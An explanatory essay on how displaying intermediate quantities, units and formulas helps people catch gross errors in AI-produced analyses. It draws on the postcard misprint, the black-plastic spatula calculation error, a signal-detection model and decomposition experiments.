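# Showing intermediate quantities so that people can check AI-produced analyses

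## What it means to show intermediate quantities

An analysis that ends in one number usually computes or assumes other numbers along the way, called intermediate quantities. For example, a cost estimate multiplies a headcount by a salary, and a forecast of hospital demand starts from a population and a rate of illness. Whoever does the analysis can report only the final answer or also show the intermediate quantities, with their units and rough sizes. This choice matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce cost estimates, forecasts and data analyses for people who did not do the work. The reviewer is the person who must decide whether to accept the result, and may be a manager, a client, a journal's referee or the user who typed the request.

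Two published errors, both made by people, show what the numbers along the way can do for a reviewer and where they fall short.

### Sixty-six billion postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked students to estimate quantities that they were unlikely to know. One question concerned a 1972 contest run by a Philadelphia radio station and a chewing-gum company, in which the area high school that sent in the most handwritten postcards won a rock concert. The station counted 66.5 million cards, but the paper printed the figure as 66.5 billion. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) acknowledged the misprint in a footnote to *Judgmental Decomposition*, a study of when it helps to estimate a quantity from its parts. The error had been missed in proofreading, and other researchers had since cited the figure without questioning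 it.

Dividing the number of cards by the U.S. population exposes the mistake. The U.S. Census Bureau's *National Population* series gives 209,896,021 people for 1972, so 66.5 billion cards comes to about 317 for every person in the country. The contest was open to the high schools of one metropolitan area.

The 1975 paper split the question into four parts that could have provided a better test: the population of metropolitan Philadelphia, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent. To use invented round numbers, if the area had five million people, with 6% in high school and half of those taking part, there would be 150,000 participants. The correct total would then require about 440 cards from each participant, or a little over an hour's work at ten seconds a card. The misprinted total would require about 440,000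 cards each, or 51 days of writing without sleep. Most readers have some sense of how many postcards a teenager can write, but not of how large 66.5 billion is. However, the paper left the four values blank for students to fill in, so nobody had a figure for cards per participant to check.

### The missing zero in the spatula study

The second case is a paper that did print its numbers, *From e-waste to living space* by Megan Liu, Sicco Brandsma and Erika Schreder, published online in *Chemosphere* in September 2024. It tested black plastic household goods for flame retardants and estimated that someone cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day of one retardant, BDE-209. It compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily intake unlikely to carry any health risk, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of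 body weight. The paper gave the reference dose for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms a day, but 7,000 times 60 is 420,000.

The estimated exposure was 83% of the miscalculated reference dose, but it is only 8% of the correct one. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, did the multiplication and published the result in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* Others noticed the error too, according to WHYY's *How does electronic waste end up in black plastic kitchen utensils?* In *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) then withdrew the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose and wrote that it was an order of magnitude lower.

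Schwarcz could do this because both factors were on the page. The three authors, the journal's reviewers and every journalist who opened the paper could see them too, but the error still stood for about three months, long enough for the *San Francisco Chronicle* to run the headline "Yes, throw out your black spatula." The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested in *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic* (2024) that reviewers could easily lose track among so many zeros, and that the authors had little urge to check a number that fitted their story so well. Schwarcz also blamed the choice of unit. In micrograms (millionths of a gram), the same line would have read 7 times 60 equals 42, which few people would let through.

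Showing the numbers did not prevent every later mistake either. Popular Science's *Recent panic over black plastic started with a math error* quoted the correction in full detail but also said that an adult could take in 12 times the recommended limit each day. This reverses the ratio, since the reference dose is 12 times the estimated exposure.

A second correction appeared a year after the paper. In *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) reported that they had misread the formula behind the exposure estimate, which they had taken from an earlier study of utensils in hot oil. Readers could not have found this mistake by multiplying 7,000 by 60. The estimate fell from 34,700 to 7,900 nanograms a day, under 2% of the reference dose.

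### Magnitudes, units and gross errors

Schwarcz did a sanity check, a quick test of whether a number is plausible, without redoing the analysis. Many sanity checks need only a number's magnitude, its rough size to the nearest power of ten. Others depend on its unit, such as whether it is in nanograms or micrograms, and per day or per kilogram per day. Without units, a reader of the spatula study would see an exposure of 34,700 beside a reference dose of 7,000 and conclude that the exposure is five times too high.

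A gross error is one large enough to change the conclusion, typically a factor of two or more, a wrong unit or a dropped term. But one analysis can support several conclusions, and an error may change only some of them. Liu and colleagues maintained that the missing zero left their conclusion intact. They were right about their main finding, since flame retardants from old electronics turn up in kitchenware whatever the reference dose is. But the zero matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to throw out a spatula, or to a regulator deciding what to tackle first. Gelman argued that if they had first reported 8% of the reference dose and then discovered that the true figure was 80%, they would hardly have said that their recommendations stayed the same. Whether an error is gross therefore depends on the decision the reviewer has to make, so the reviewer needs to have that decision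 in mind before choosing which numbers to check.

### Language models and reasoning traces

Most AI systems that write analyses use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which fragment of text is likely to come next. It writes by adding one likely fragment at a time. It produces numbers the same way, unless its developers have also given it a calculator, a spreadsheet or a way to run code.

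Developers have recently improved these models considerably by having them write more before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes "reasoning systems" that use extra computing power on intermediate steps before giving a final answer, with the clearest gains in mathematics, coding and science. A model's reasoning trace is the step-by-step text it shows before or beside its answer.

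A trace is more text from the same program that wrote the answer, and its steps may not be the ones that produced that answer. A reviewer can therefore be misled by reading it like a pupil's written working. Researchers call the degree to which a trace shows the steps that produced the answer its faithfulness. When a system does its arithmetic by running code, however, the subtotals are stored values, and the system can print the exact numbers used to calculate the result.

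### Four things a system can show

"Showing the work" covers at least four kinds of display. The second corrected version of the spatula estimate can illustrate all of them, because Liu and colleagues wrote the calculation out as 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117 = 7,897.5 nanograms a day.

| Display | The spatula estimate in that form | What a reviewer can test with it |
|---|---|---|
| Values alone | 0.27; 250,000; 0.117; 7,897.5 | Whether the last number follows from the others, for a reviewer who can guess how they combine |
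| Values with units and sources | A median BDE-209 level of 250,000 nanograms per gram in four contaminated utensils; a transfer rate into hot oil of 11.7%, from experiments of 2018; an intake of 7,900 nanograms a day | Whether each value is plausible and matches its source |
| Formulas or code | Intake = 0.27 × concentration × transfer rate | Whether the steps suit the question, and whether a term is missing |
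| A prose trace | Sentences that explain which utensils the authors counted and why | Whether the reasons behind the choices hold up |

From the bare values, a reviewer can confirm little more than the multiplication. Units make it possible to check the inputs too. Multiplying a concentration in nanograms per gram by a fraction and by 0.27 gives nanograms per day only if the 0.27 is in grams per day, so a reviewer who knows the other units can work out what kind of quantity the unexplained number must be and ask whether it is reasonable. Catching a mistake like the one behind the second correction requires the formulas, and the reviewer must still compare them with the original source, because a misread formula can be internally consistent.

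Prose can explain the choices behind a calculation, which the other displays leave out. Liu and colleagues explained that they based the new figure on four of the nine kitchen utensils they had analyzed. They dropped two peelers, which they did not expect to touch hot oil, and three utensils with too little BDE-209 to quantify. They wanted a worst case for someone who owns a contaminated utensil. Leaving out the three nearly clean utensils raises the median, and a reviewer interested in the average kitchen might object. A reviewer who saw only the values and the formula would not have known to raise that objection. But prose takes longer to read, scatters its numbers among sentences, and can make a weak step sound reasonable.

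Many systems combine these displays. Distinguishing them matters mostly for interpreting the evidence, because researchers have used the words "explanations" and "steps" for very different displays. A finding about paragraphs of reasoning may not hold for a short table of subtotals with units.

### What there is to find out

AI systems now do work that a colleague would once have done, and the people who receive it seem to change little. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults in July 2026, found that 46% of those who analyze data at work use AI for it. Data analysis was also the task that respondents most often said had passed to AI from a coworker or contractor. Across all the tasks in the survey, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. A careful reader would also leave a correct analysis alone, so this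 figure doesn't prove that workers were careless.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring how carefully people check AI output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something such as a document or code, users gave more instructions than in other conversations, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower and the share who questioned the model's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. The differences are small, and Anthropic notes that people may have tested the output outside the conversation. Some errors do seem to reach clients. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than six in ten financial services professionals believe flawed AI content has appeared in work delivered to clients, though this measures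 their beliefs, not the number of errors.

A reviewer who redid every analysis from the start would lose much of the time the AI system saved. Sanity checks are quicker. Do reviewers catch more gross errors in these checks when they see the intermediate quantities as well as the final answer, and how much review time and how many false alarms (errors reported in correct work) does this add?

We cannot tell from the postcard and spatula examples how much showing intermediate quantities helps people catch errors. We know about both errors only because somebody eventually caught them, and nobody counted the readers who looked at 7,000, 60 and 42,000 and saw nothing wrong. Field audits can provide better evidence of how common such errors are. To measure the effect of showing these quantities, experimenters have to give similar reviewers the same analyses, with errors planted in some, and vary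 only what the reviewers see.

They also have to report more than the detection rate, the share of real errors that reviewers notice, because a reviewer who rejects everything will score 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 analyses in 100 contain a gross error. With the intermediate quantities shown, reviewers catch four of these errors instead of two, but they spend two more minutes reading each analysis and raise false alarms on ten of the 95 sound analyses instead of two. Each additional error caught then takes 100 more minutes of reading and comes with four more needless investigations. An engineer checking the load on a bridge would accept that, but someone reviewing a rough sales forecast might not.

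## Why intermediate quantities could reveal errors, and when they could not

In a sanity check, a reviewer compares a number with a rough expectation and objects if the two are too far apart. The vaguer the expectation, the larger an error has to be before the reviewer objects. Few people could say whether American factories make ten million or a billion pairs of men's pants a year, but most would question an estimate in which the average man buys twenty pairs a year. A small model of this comparison can illustrate when intermediate quantities should help and roughly how much, though its results are not measurements. The model is a version of signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise.

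### A model of noticing an error

Suppose an AI system estimates how many pairs of men's pants US factories made in a year of the early 1990s. It assumes that the population is 250 million, that half are male, that each male buys two pairs a year, and that US factories make half of those pairs. Multiplying these gives 125 million. These factors are invented, but MacGregor and Armstrong put the same question to volunteers and gave 124 million as the correct figure.

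The reviewer has a rough expectation for each factor and for the product. People are usually wrong about unfamiliar quantities by multiples, so the model measures distance on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold step has the same length. Let *s* be one standard deviation of the reviewer's uncertainty, written as a factor. About two-thirds of the time, the true value lies within a factor of *s* of what the reviewer expects. An error that multiplies a number by *k* then moves it by

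*z* = log *k* ÷ log *s*

standard deviations.

The volunteers' answers suggest a realistic *s* for the final figure. The middle half of their direct guesses ran from 1 million to 100 million. If the logarithms of the guesses follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is a factor of 30. The model uses this spread between people in place of one person's uncertainty, and it does not account for most of the guesses being too low.

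If the system enters 20 pairs per person instead of two, it reports 1.25 billion. In the final answer, this tenfold error is only log 10 ÷ log 30 = 0.7 standard deviations from what the reviewer expects. If the reviewer knows to within a factor of 2 how many pairs a man buys, the same error in that number is log 10 ÷ log 2 = 3.3 standard deviations from what they expect. We can calculate detection rates by assuming that the reviewer queries any number more than 1.96 standard deviations from what they expect, which would falsely flag 5% of correct numbers.

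| What the reviewer compares | One standard deviation | Distance of a tenfold error | Chance of querying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer with a direct guess | A factor of 30 | 0.7 | 10% |
| The final answer with the product of the reviewer's own four guesses | A factor of 4 | 1.7 | 38% |
| The wrong factor with a guess at that factor | A factor of 2 | 3.3 | 91% |

The 38% figure assumes that a reviewer takes only the formula from the system and fills in their own guesses. Multiplying four guesses, each good to within a factor of 2, gives a product good to within a factor of 4 rather than 16, because independent mistakes partly cancel. In general, the product of *n* independent, equally uncertain guesses is √*n* times as uncertain as each guess on a log scale, so an error in one factor stands out √*n* times as much when the reviewer checks that factor as when they check the product.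 Some of the benefit of showing the steps may therefore come from giving reviewers a formula for their own estimate. The formula helps less if their guesses are all too high or all too low, and *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a guide to estimating quantities from their parts, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to such correlated errors.

The parts can be as hard to judge as the whole. When MacGregor and Armstrong asked how many Argentines immigrate to the United States each year, guesses about each part varied as much as guesses about the total. A tenfold error in one of those parts would be no easier to notice than a tenfold error in the answer. In a business, the total can even be easier to judge than the parts. A manager may know last year's total spending to within 5% but have no idea what a reasonable price per unit is.

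### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose the system that entered 20 pairs per person also uses a US population of 31 million, which is too low by a factor of eight. The two errors nearly cancel, so the answer, 155 million, is only about a quarter too high. Even a reviewer who knew the true total to within a factor of 2 would have no reason to object. The errors in the two inputs, however, are 3.3 and 3.0 standard deviations, so a reviewer who checks both has a 99% chance of querying at least one.

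An answer that is a quarter too high may be good enough for the decision at hand, in which case neither error matters for that decision. But the errors can cause trouble when somebody reuses the calculation. If a colleague corrects the pairs per person but overlooks the error in the population, the answer falls to about 16 million, an eighth of the correct figure.

Auditors have to plan for the same problem. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard *AS 2305* covers tests that compare accounts with expected figures. It states that offsetting factors can hide misstatements, and that a detailed comparison, such as one by month instead of by year, generally has a better chance of catching a misstatement of a given size.

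Errors in the same direction cause the opposite problem, because small errors in the components multiply into a large error in the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. If all four factors in the pants model are doubled, each is only one standard deviation too high, but the answer is 16 times what it should be. A reviewer who checks the four factors separately has about an even chance of querying at least one, and a reviewer who compares the answer with the product of their own four guesses does equally well. But the four separate checks raise a false alarm on 19% of sound analyses, against 5% for the single check, so checking the final answer works better when many small errors compound.

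This may explain a result that seems to conflict with the auditors' rule. Law and Willett, in *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, simulated such audit checks and counted both missed errors and false alarms. Some annual checks did better than the corresponding monthly ones. For example, suppose a firm's monthly sales average $1 million, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and it overstates its yearly sales by $1.2 million. If it books the whole overstatement in June, June's figure is off by six standard deviations and the year's by only 1.7. If it spreads the overstatement evenly, each month is off by half a standard deviation, but the year is still off by 1.7, so the yearly total is the better test. Reviewers who see the intermediate quantities should therefore still check the total.

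### False alarms, attention and anchoring

Each number shown also gives a reviewer another chance to question a correct one. If a reviewer checks ten correct numbers, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The reviewer can bring this back to 5% by querying only numbers more than 2.8 standard deviations from what they expect, but this lowers the chance of catching the tenfold error in pairs per person from 91% to 70%.

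Even 70% is much better than the 10% that a reviewer catches with only the final answer, though that reviewer could also catch more by being more suspicious. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example from a similar model, in which an organization's automated checker fails and its out-of-practice staff take over. Raising the staff's false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors they detect from 21.5% to 50.6%. In the pants example, a reviewer who accepted false alarms on 40% of sound answers would catch half of the tenfold errors from the answer alone. Displays can therefore be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate.

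False alarms may be quicker to resolve when they concern an intermediate quantity rather than the final result. A reviewer who doubts the population figure can look it up in a minute, but one who doubts only the final figure of 125 million doesn't know where to start.

The detection rates also assume that the reviewer checks every number. If the reviewer has time to check only two of the ten, picked at random, the chance of catching the tenfold error falls from 91% to 18%. Reviewers can improve on this by starting with the numbers that matter most or that they know best, provided the layout lets them find those numbers. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who checked a computer-using AI agent's work by reading a long list of its steps missed small errors with large effects. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*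 (2018) found that some kinds of added complexity slow people's checking far more than others, so length is only part of the difficulty.

Displaying a value can also make an error harder to notice if the reviewer reads it before forming an expectation. Seeing "20 pairs" may make 20 seem less strange, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the reviewer's expectation moves halfway toward the displayed value on the logarithmic scale, and the reviewer keeps the same rule for objecting, the detection rate for the tenfold error falls from 91% to 27%. The PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* (2024) proposed to forbid an extreme version of this, called "circular auditing", in which an auditor builds the expected figure from the company's own figure. A reviewer of AI output can take a similar precaution by writing down rough values for the most important factors before opening the analysis.

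### Checking arithmetic and units

A reviewer who sees the inputs to a step can redo it without knowing what result to expect. Multiplying 7,000 by 60 again would reveal the missing zero in the black plastic study, even though both inputs were right.

A reviewer can also use units to check the analysis, by writing the unit beside every number and carrying the units through the arithmetic. Multiplying or dividing two quantities multiplies or divides their units, while adding, subtracting or comparing them requires the units to be the same. The resulting unit should match the one expected for the answer.

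In the black plastic study, checking units shows that the intake of 34,700 nanograms a day can't be compared directly with the reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The mismatch also shows what is missing, a body weight in kilograms. Multiplying the reference dose by 60 kilograms cancels "per kilogram" and leaves both quantities in nanograms a day. Checking units also catches a division done as a multiplication, or a monthly cost added to a yearly one. It requires no knowledge of flame retardants, so software can do it too. A mismatch always means that something is wrong, though the error may be only in a label.

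But a calculation with the right units can still give a number of the wrong size. Multiplying nanograms per kilogram per day by kilograms gives nanograms a day, whether the reference dose comes out as 42,000 or 420,000. Checking units also misses mistakes in numbers without units, such as percentages. Liu and colleagues included a transfer rate of 11.7% in their corrected intake of 7,900 nanograms a day. Without it, the intake would be 67,500 nanograms a day. If someone types a value in micrograms into a column headed "nanograms", the units will agree but the number will be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A reviewer has to catch these mistakes by noticing that a number is too large or too small, or by redoing the arithmetic.

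### What the displayed numbers leave out

When an analysis leaves out a term, reviewers have no value for that term to check for plausibility. For example, a cost estimate that omits half of the true cost is too low by a factor of 2, even if every cost it lists is correct.

People are bad at noticing such gaps. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. They estimated what share of failures each cause accounted for, including a category called "all other problems". For one group, the experimenters had removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The share for "other" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8% to cover the removed causes, but it only doubled. In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing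 branches also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. They found that the missing causes do not come readily to mind and that unclear categories add to the problem. A neat table of subtotals could similarly lead a reviewer to check the quantities shown and overlook any that are missing.

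Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI-written chain of reasoning about a moral scenario and asked whether it contained an error. When the researchers had removed an important premise or step, 39% of readers reported an error, compared with 69% for a contradiction, 66% for an invented detail and 16% for sound reasoning. The percentages may not carry over to calculations, but the low figure for omissions fits the fault-tree results.

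An independent check on the total can sometimes expose an omission. According to AS 2305, comparing total salaries with the number of employees may reveal unauthorized payments that tests of individual transactions would not show, and such comparisons can also point to unrecorded transactions. This works only if the reviewer has a good estimate of what the total should be. Otherwise, the best approach is probably for the reviewer to list, before reading the analysis, the terms it should contain.

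An analysis can also answer the wrong question. Suppose a manager asks how much the firm would save by closing an office, and the AI system returns the office's current running costs. The rent, the salaries and their sum may all be right, but the firm would save less than that if it moved some of the staff elsewhere and kept paying them. The manager can catch this error by comparing what the system calculated with the request, and a sentence describing the calculation would help more than extra figures.

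A reviewer can also miss bad source data. A salary from an outdated survey may look reasonable, especially if the reviewer's own expectation comes from the same survey. The misread formula in the black plastic study made the exposure estimate 4.4 times too high. Few readers could estimate nanograms of flame retardant to within a factor of 4, so they would have had to check the source to find the error.

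### Making the answer cheaper to verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an AI explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the system's answer. Describing how the system reached the answer is not enough. Their main example is an AI system that predicts whether a path leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. A person who doubts the answer would have to search the whole maze, but if the system draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds. Most explanations in the research literature don't make the answer this easy to verify. They show, for example, which words in a film review most influenced the system's verdict, and those words can look convincing even when the verdict is wrong.

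Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies, comparing a person and an AI system working together with either working alone. Together they did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. They did better in only three of the other 24, and in those cases people did just as well with the system's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments when the results were already known, and five cases are not many.

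Intermediate quantities cannot prove an answer correct the way a path drawn through a maze can, because ten plausible factors can still be the wrong ones. But finding a gross error is easier than confirming an answer, since a reviewer needs to find only one number that cannot be right. Fok and Weld accept that partial verification can help if it makes checking easy enough, and suggest that drawing 90% of the path through a maze might do this. They also note that explanations have sometimes helped people catch an AI system's egregious errors, though they think this is rare.

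One reason intermediate quantities could fail to reveal errors is that AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. In the detection model, this is a problem for small errors but not for large ones. If a reviewer knows a quantity to within a factor of 2, a twofold error is one standard deviation of the reviewer's uncertainty, and the reviewer queries it only 17% of the time. The reviewer queries a tenfold error 91% of the time.

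Their other reason is that finding a flaw in the explanation doesn't give the person the right answer. The answer may be right anyway, and if it is wrong, the person must solve the problem from scratch. This is less of a problem for calculations. A reviewer who finds a population of 31 million that should be 250 million can correct it and multiply again, keeping the rest of the work. The objection is stronger when the bad step is a choice of method, because everything after it may have to change.

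In another of their maze examples, the system has to identify which of three exits has the shortest path. They argue that drawing only the winning path would not help much, because the person couldn't compare it with the others. The system would have to draw the best path to each exit. Similarly, an AI analysis that recommends the cheapest of three suppliers needs to show the intermediate quantities for all three, because a gross error in a rejected bid can change the recommendation just as easily as one in the winning bid.

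Verification also depends on what the reviewer knows. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people guessed professions from short biographies with the help of an AI system. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the system. When the system was wrong about an easy biography, people who saw the highlighted words agreed with it less often than those who did not. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder and disappeared for the hardest. The evidence is modest, because the pattern was statistically significant for agreement with the system but not for the accuracy of people's answers. Highlighted words also differ from quantities that a reviewer can look up. Still, the result fits Fok and Weld's argument, since people who cannot judge the answer have nothing to compare the explanation with.

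*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an essay on generative AI in university mathematics, makes a related objection. Some answers are easy to check, for example by substituting a solution back into its equation. But AI is most useful for unfamiliar problems and loosely defined modeling, where no easy check exists and reviewers must be able to do the work themselves. This objection seems too pessimistic about gross errors. Someone who couldn't build a forecast of hospital demand may still know the city's population and notice if the forecast uses the wrong figure. But the essay is right that reviewers who couldn't do the work will usually miss a poor choice of model or a missing term.

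Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation need not be faithful to the system's real reasoning as long as it allows verification. For a short calculation, this is true if the reviewer can get the answer from the displayed numbers, because those numbers then support the answer however the system arrived at it. It is not true if the reviewer cannot or does not redo the arithmetic. A system might show a population of 250 million but calculate with 31 million, and the reviewer would approve a number the system never used.

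### Conditions for a benefit

Designers already use Fok and Weld's idea. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, recommends explanations that help people check an answer, but it warns that measures against overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI output, can backfire and that designers should test them with real users. For intermediate quantities, the arguments above come down to four conditions that such tests can examine:

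- The reviewer knows at least some of the parts better than the whole. Experimenters can measure this by asking people to estimate both and comparing the spread of their answers.
- The reviewer looks at the parts, including the one that is wrong. Detection rates from people told to inspect a particular number will be too high for ordinary reading.
- The reviewer can check the parts cheaply, from memory, by arithmetic or by opening a source.
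- The displayed numbers are the ones that the system used, or the reviewer can recompute the answer from them. Most experiments with planted errors guarantee this by design, which an AI system in ordinary use may not.

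## Experiments on estimating a whole from its parts

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people judge the parts of a calculation better than its result. They ask some people to estimate an unfamiliar quantity directly and others to estimate its parts, a method called decomposition. When the parts are rough guesses, it is also called Fermi estimation. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) recorded Argentine volunteers using this method in an online chat to estimate the number of steps in the staircase inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. The volunteers guessed that the monument was 70 meters tall, like a 20-floor building, and that ten steps per floor would make 200. The correct answer is 206.

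### The first experiments

Armstrong and colleagues gave 151 business students three or five questions each. In each class, a randomly chosen half answered the questions directly, and the other half estimated only the parts. Two of the researchers and another professor had chosen the parts without knowing the correct answers. The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and if the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5.

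Several classes answered the same questions under different conditions, which gave 13 comparisons. The median error was lower with decomposition in 11 of them, and in nine the difference was statistically significant. Decomposition also reduced gross errors. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones. Decomposition made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students already knew to within a factor of about 1.4. On the postcard question, it reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, but these errors were still too large for the estimates to be useful.

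In 1988, Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic followed this with a similar study of 16 questions. MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalyzed 11 of them. Six, such as the number of cigarettes or the amount of mail, had answers of more than seven digits, and people's guesses varied widely. On these, the average direct estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 99, and the average decomposed estimate by a factor of 3. The other five, such as the number of physicians, had smaller answers that people largely agreed on. Decomposition raised the typical error on these from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. All these figures are errors in group averages, in which individual mistakes partly cancel, so one person's errors would usually be larger.

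### Ten questions and 280 volunteers

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment, in which 280 volunteers recruited through advertisements in a student newspaper made 1,078 estimates. Each volunteer either estimated the quantities directly or estimated the parts of a breakdown supplied by the researchers. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios for each question.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error of decomposed estimates |
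|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in the US per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
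| US auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made in the US per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 4.243 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

For the six large quantities, decomposition reduced the median error from about 27 to about 8.5, or roughly threefold. MacGregor and Armstrong overstate this as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy". Their figure comes from subtracting the decomposed error from the direct error for each question and taking the median difference, which is 19.8. But a difference is not a ratio. Falls from 33.9 to 1.7 and from 133.9 to 101.7 are both differences of 32.2, but only the first is a twentyfold improvement. Decomposition helped on five of the six questions, though only the results for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant on their own.

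They calculated in the same way that decomposition increased error by 458% for the four small quantities. Most of that increase comes from the estimates of immigrants and bank failures. Decomposition made little difference to estimates of the number of presidents and improved estimates of the coin's circumference.

### Auto accidents and Argentine immigrants

When people estimated the number of auto accidents directly, the middle half of their guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, far below the true figure of 24.1 million. With decomposition, the middle half ran from 1.2 million to 63 million. People disagreed more, but this range included the true figure. Close agreement can therefore make people look better informed about a total than they are, because they may all be wrong in the same direction. To learn whether reviewers judge parts better than wholes, experimenters should compare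 the guesses with the true values as well as with each other.

The average error of 1.9 for decomposed accident estimates doesn't fit this range. If a quarter of the volunteers guessed 1.2 million or less, they were wrong by a factor of at least 20. Their errors and those of the quarter who guessed 63 million or more would make the average error at least 2.5, even if everyone else was exactly right. One of the published figures must be wrong, but the improvement is large either way.

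For the number of Argentine immigrants, the middle half of direct guesses ran from 2,000 to 20,000, and the middle half of decomposed estimates from about 4,000 to 550,000. People were as unsure about each part as about the total, so multiplying the parts widened the range. Both ends of the range also rose, and more than three-quarters of the decomposed estimates were above the true figure of 2,800. Independent errors that were as often too low as too high would have widened the range in both directions, so people must have tended to overestimate the parts. Multiplying compounds such errors, so if two parts are each seven times too high, their product is 49 times too high.

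One of the parts was the US population, and people's estimates of it had a median error of about a factor of two. This surprised MacGregor and Armstrong, who had assumed that everyone roughly knew it. An AI system can look up the population, which removes this source of error. But a reviewer who is unsure of the population might not notice if the system used the wrong figure.

For six of the ten questions, MacGregor and Armstrong compared how much people's guesses varied for the parts and for the whole. By this measure, the parts were easier than the whole for only three questions: the coin, the presidents and the wheat. Decomposition reduced the error for the coin and the wheat and increased it slightly for the presidents. It also increased the error for all three questions whose parts were not easier.

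People could not have predicted whether decomposition would help from how little they knew about the total. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their knowledge of wheat production at 2.2 on average, and their rating for Argentine immigration was almost exactly the same. Yet decomposition cut the error for wheat by a factor of almost seven and increased the error for immigration by a factor of almost ten. A reviewer who has no idea what the answer should be still has to ask whether the parts are more familiar than the whole.

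### Splitting a task does not cure overconfidence

A reviewer also needs to know how far a correct number might be from what they expect. MacGregor and Armstrong's volunteers were poor judges of this. On average, those who estimated directly thought that 38.9% of their answers would fall within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% did. Those who estimated the parts expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Decomposition made people slightly less overconfident, perhaps because the extra work made the questions seem harder.

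*Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997) found no such improvement. In two experiments, advanced programming students estimated how long they would take to write specific pieces of software, both for whole projects and for the subtasks. They gave ranges of possible times with probabilities attached. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% at either end of these ranges, where only about 2% should have. Neither splitting the projects into subtasks nor training in estimation made the ranges more realistic. A procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did improve them.

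These students were predicting their own future work, which is harder in some ways than judging a population or a price. But reviewers this overconfident would flag many correct numbers as implausible. It might help to ask reviewers to write down the lowest and highest values they would accept, and then to widen that range.

### Multiplying probabilities

Forecasters often decompose probabilities. To estimate the chance that a new drug reaches the market, they might multiply the chance that it passes its trials by the chance that regulators approve it if it does. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether this improves forecasts. Critics argue that the method makes events seem too unlikely, because every added condition lowers the product. The post quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers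 had rarely compared decomposed forecasts with forecasts from a control group, and that many proposed methods rested on "an act of faith". In most of the successful tests in that review, researchers split a series of past figures into components such as trend and season, which is very different from multiplying probabilities.

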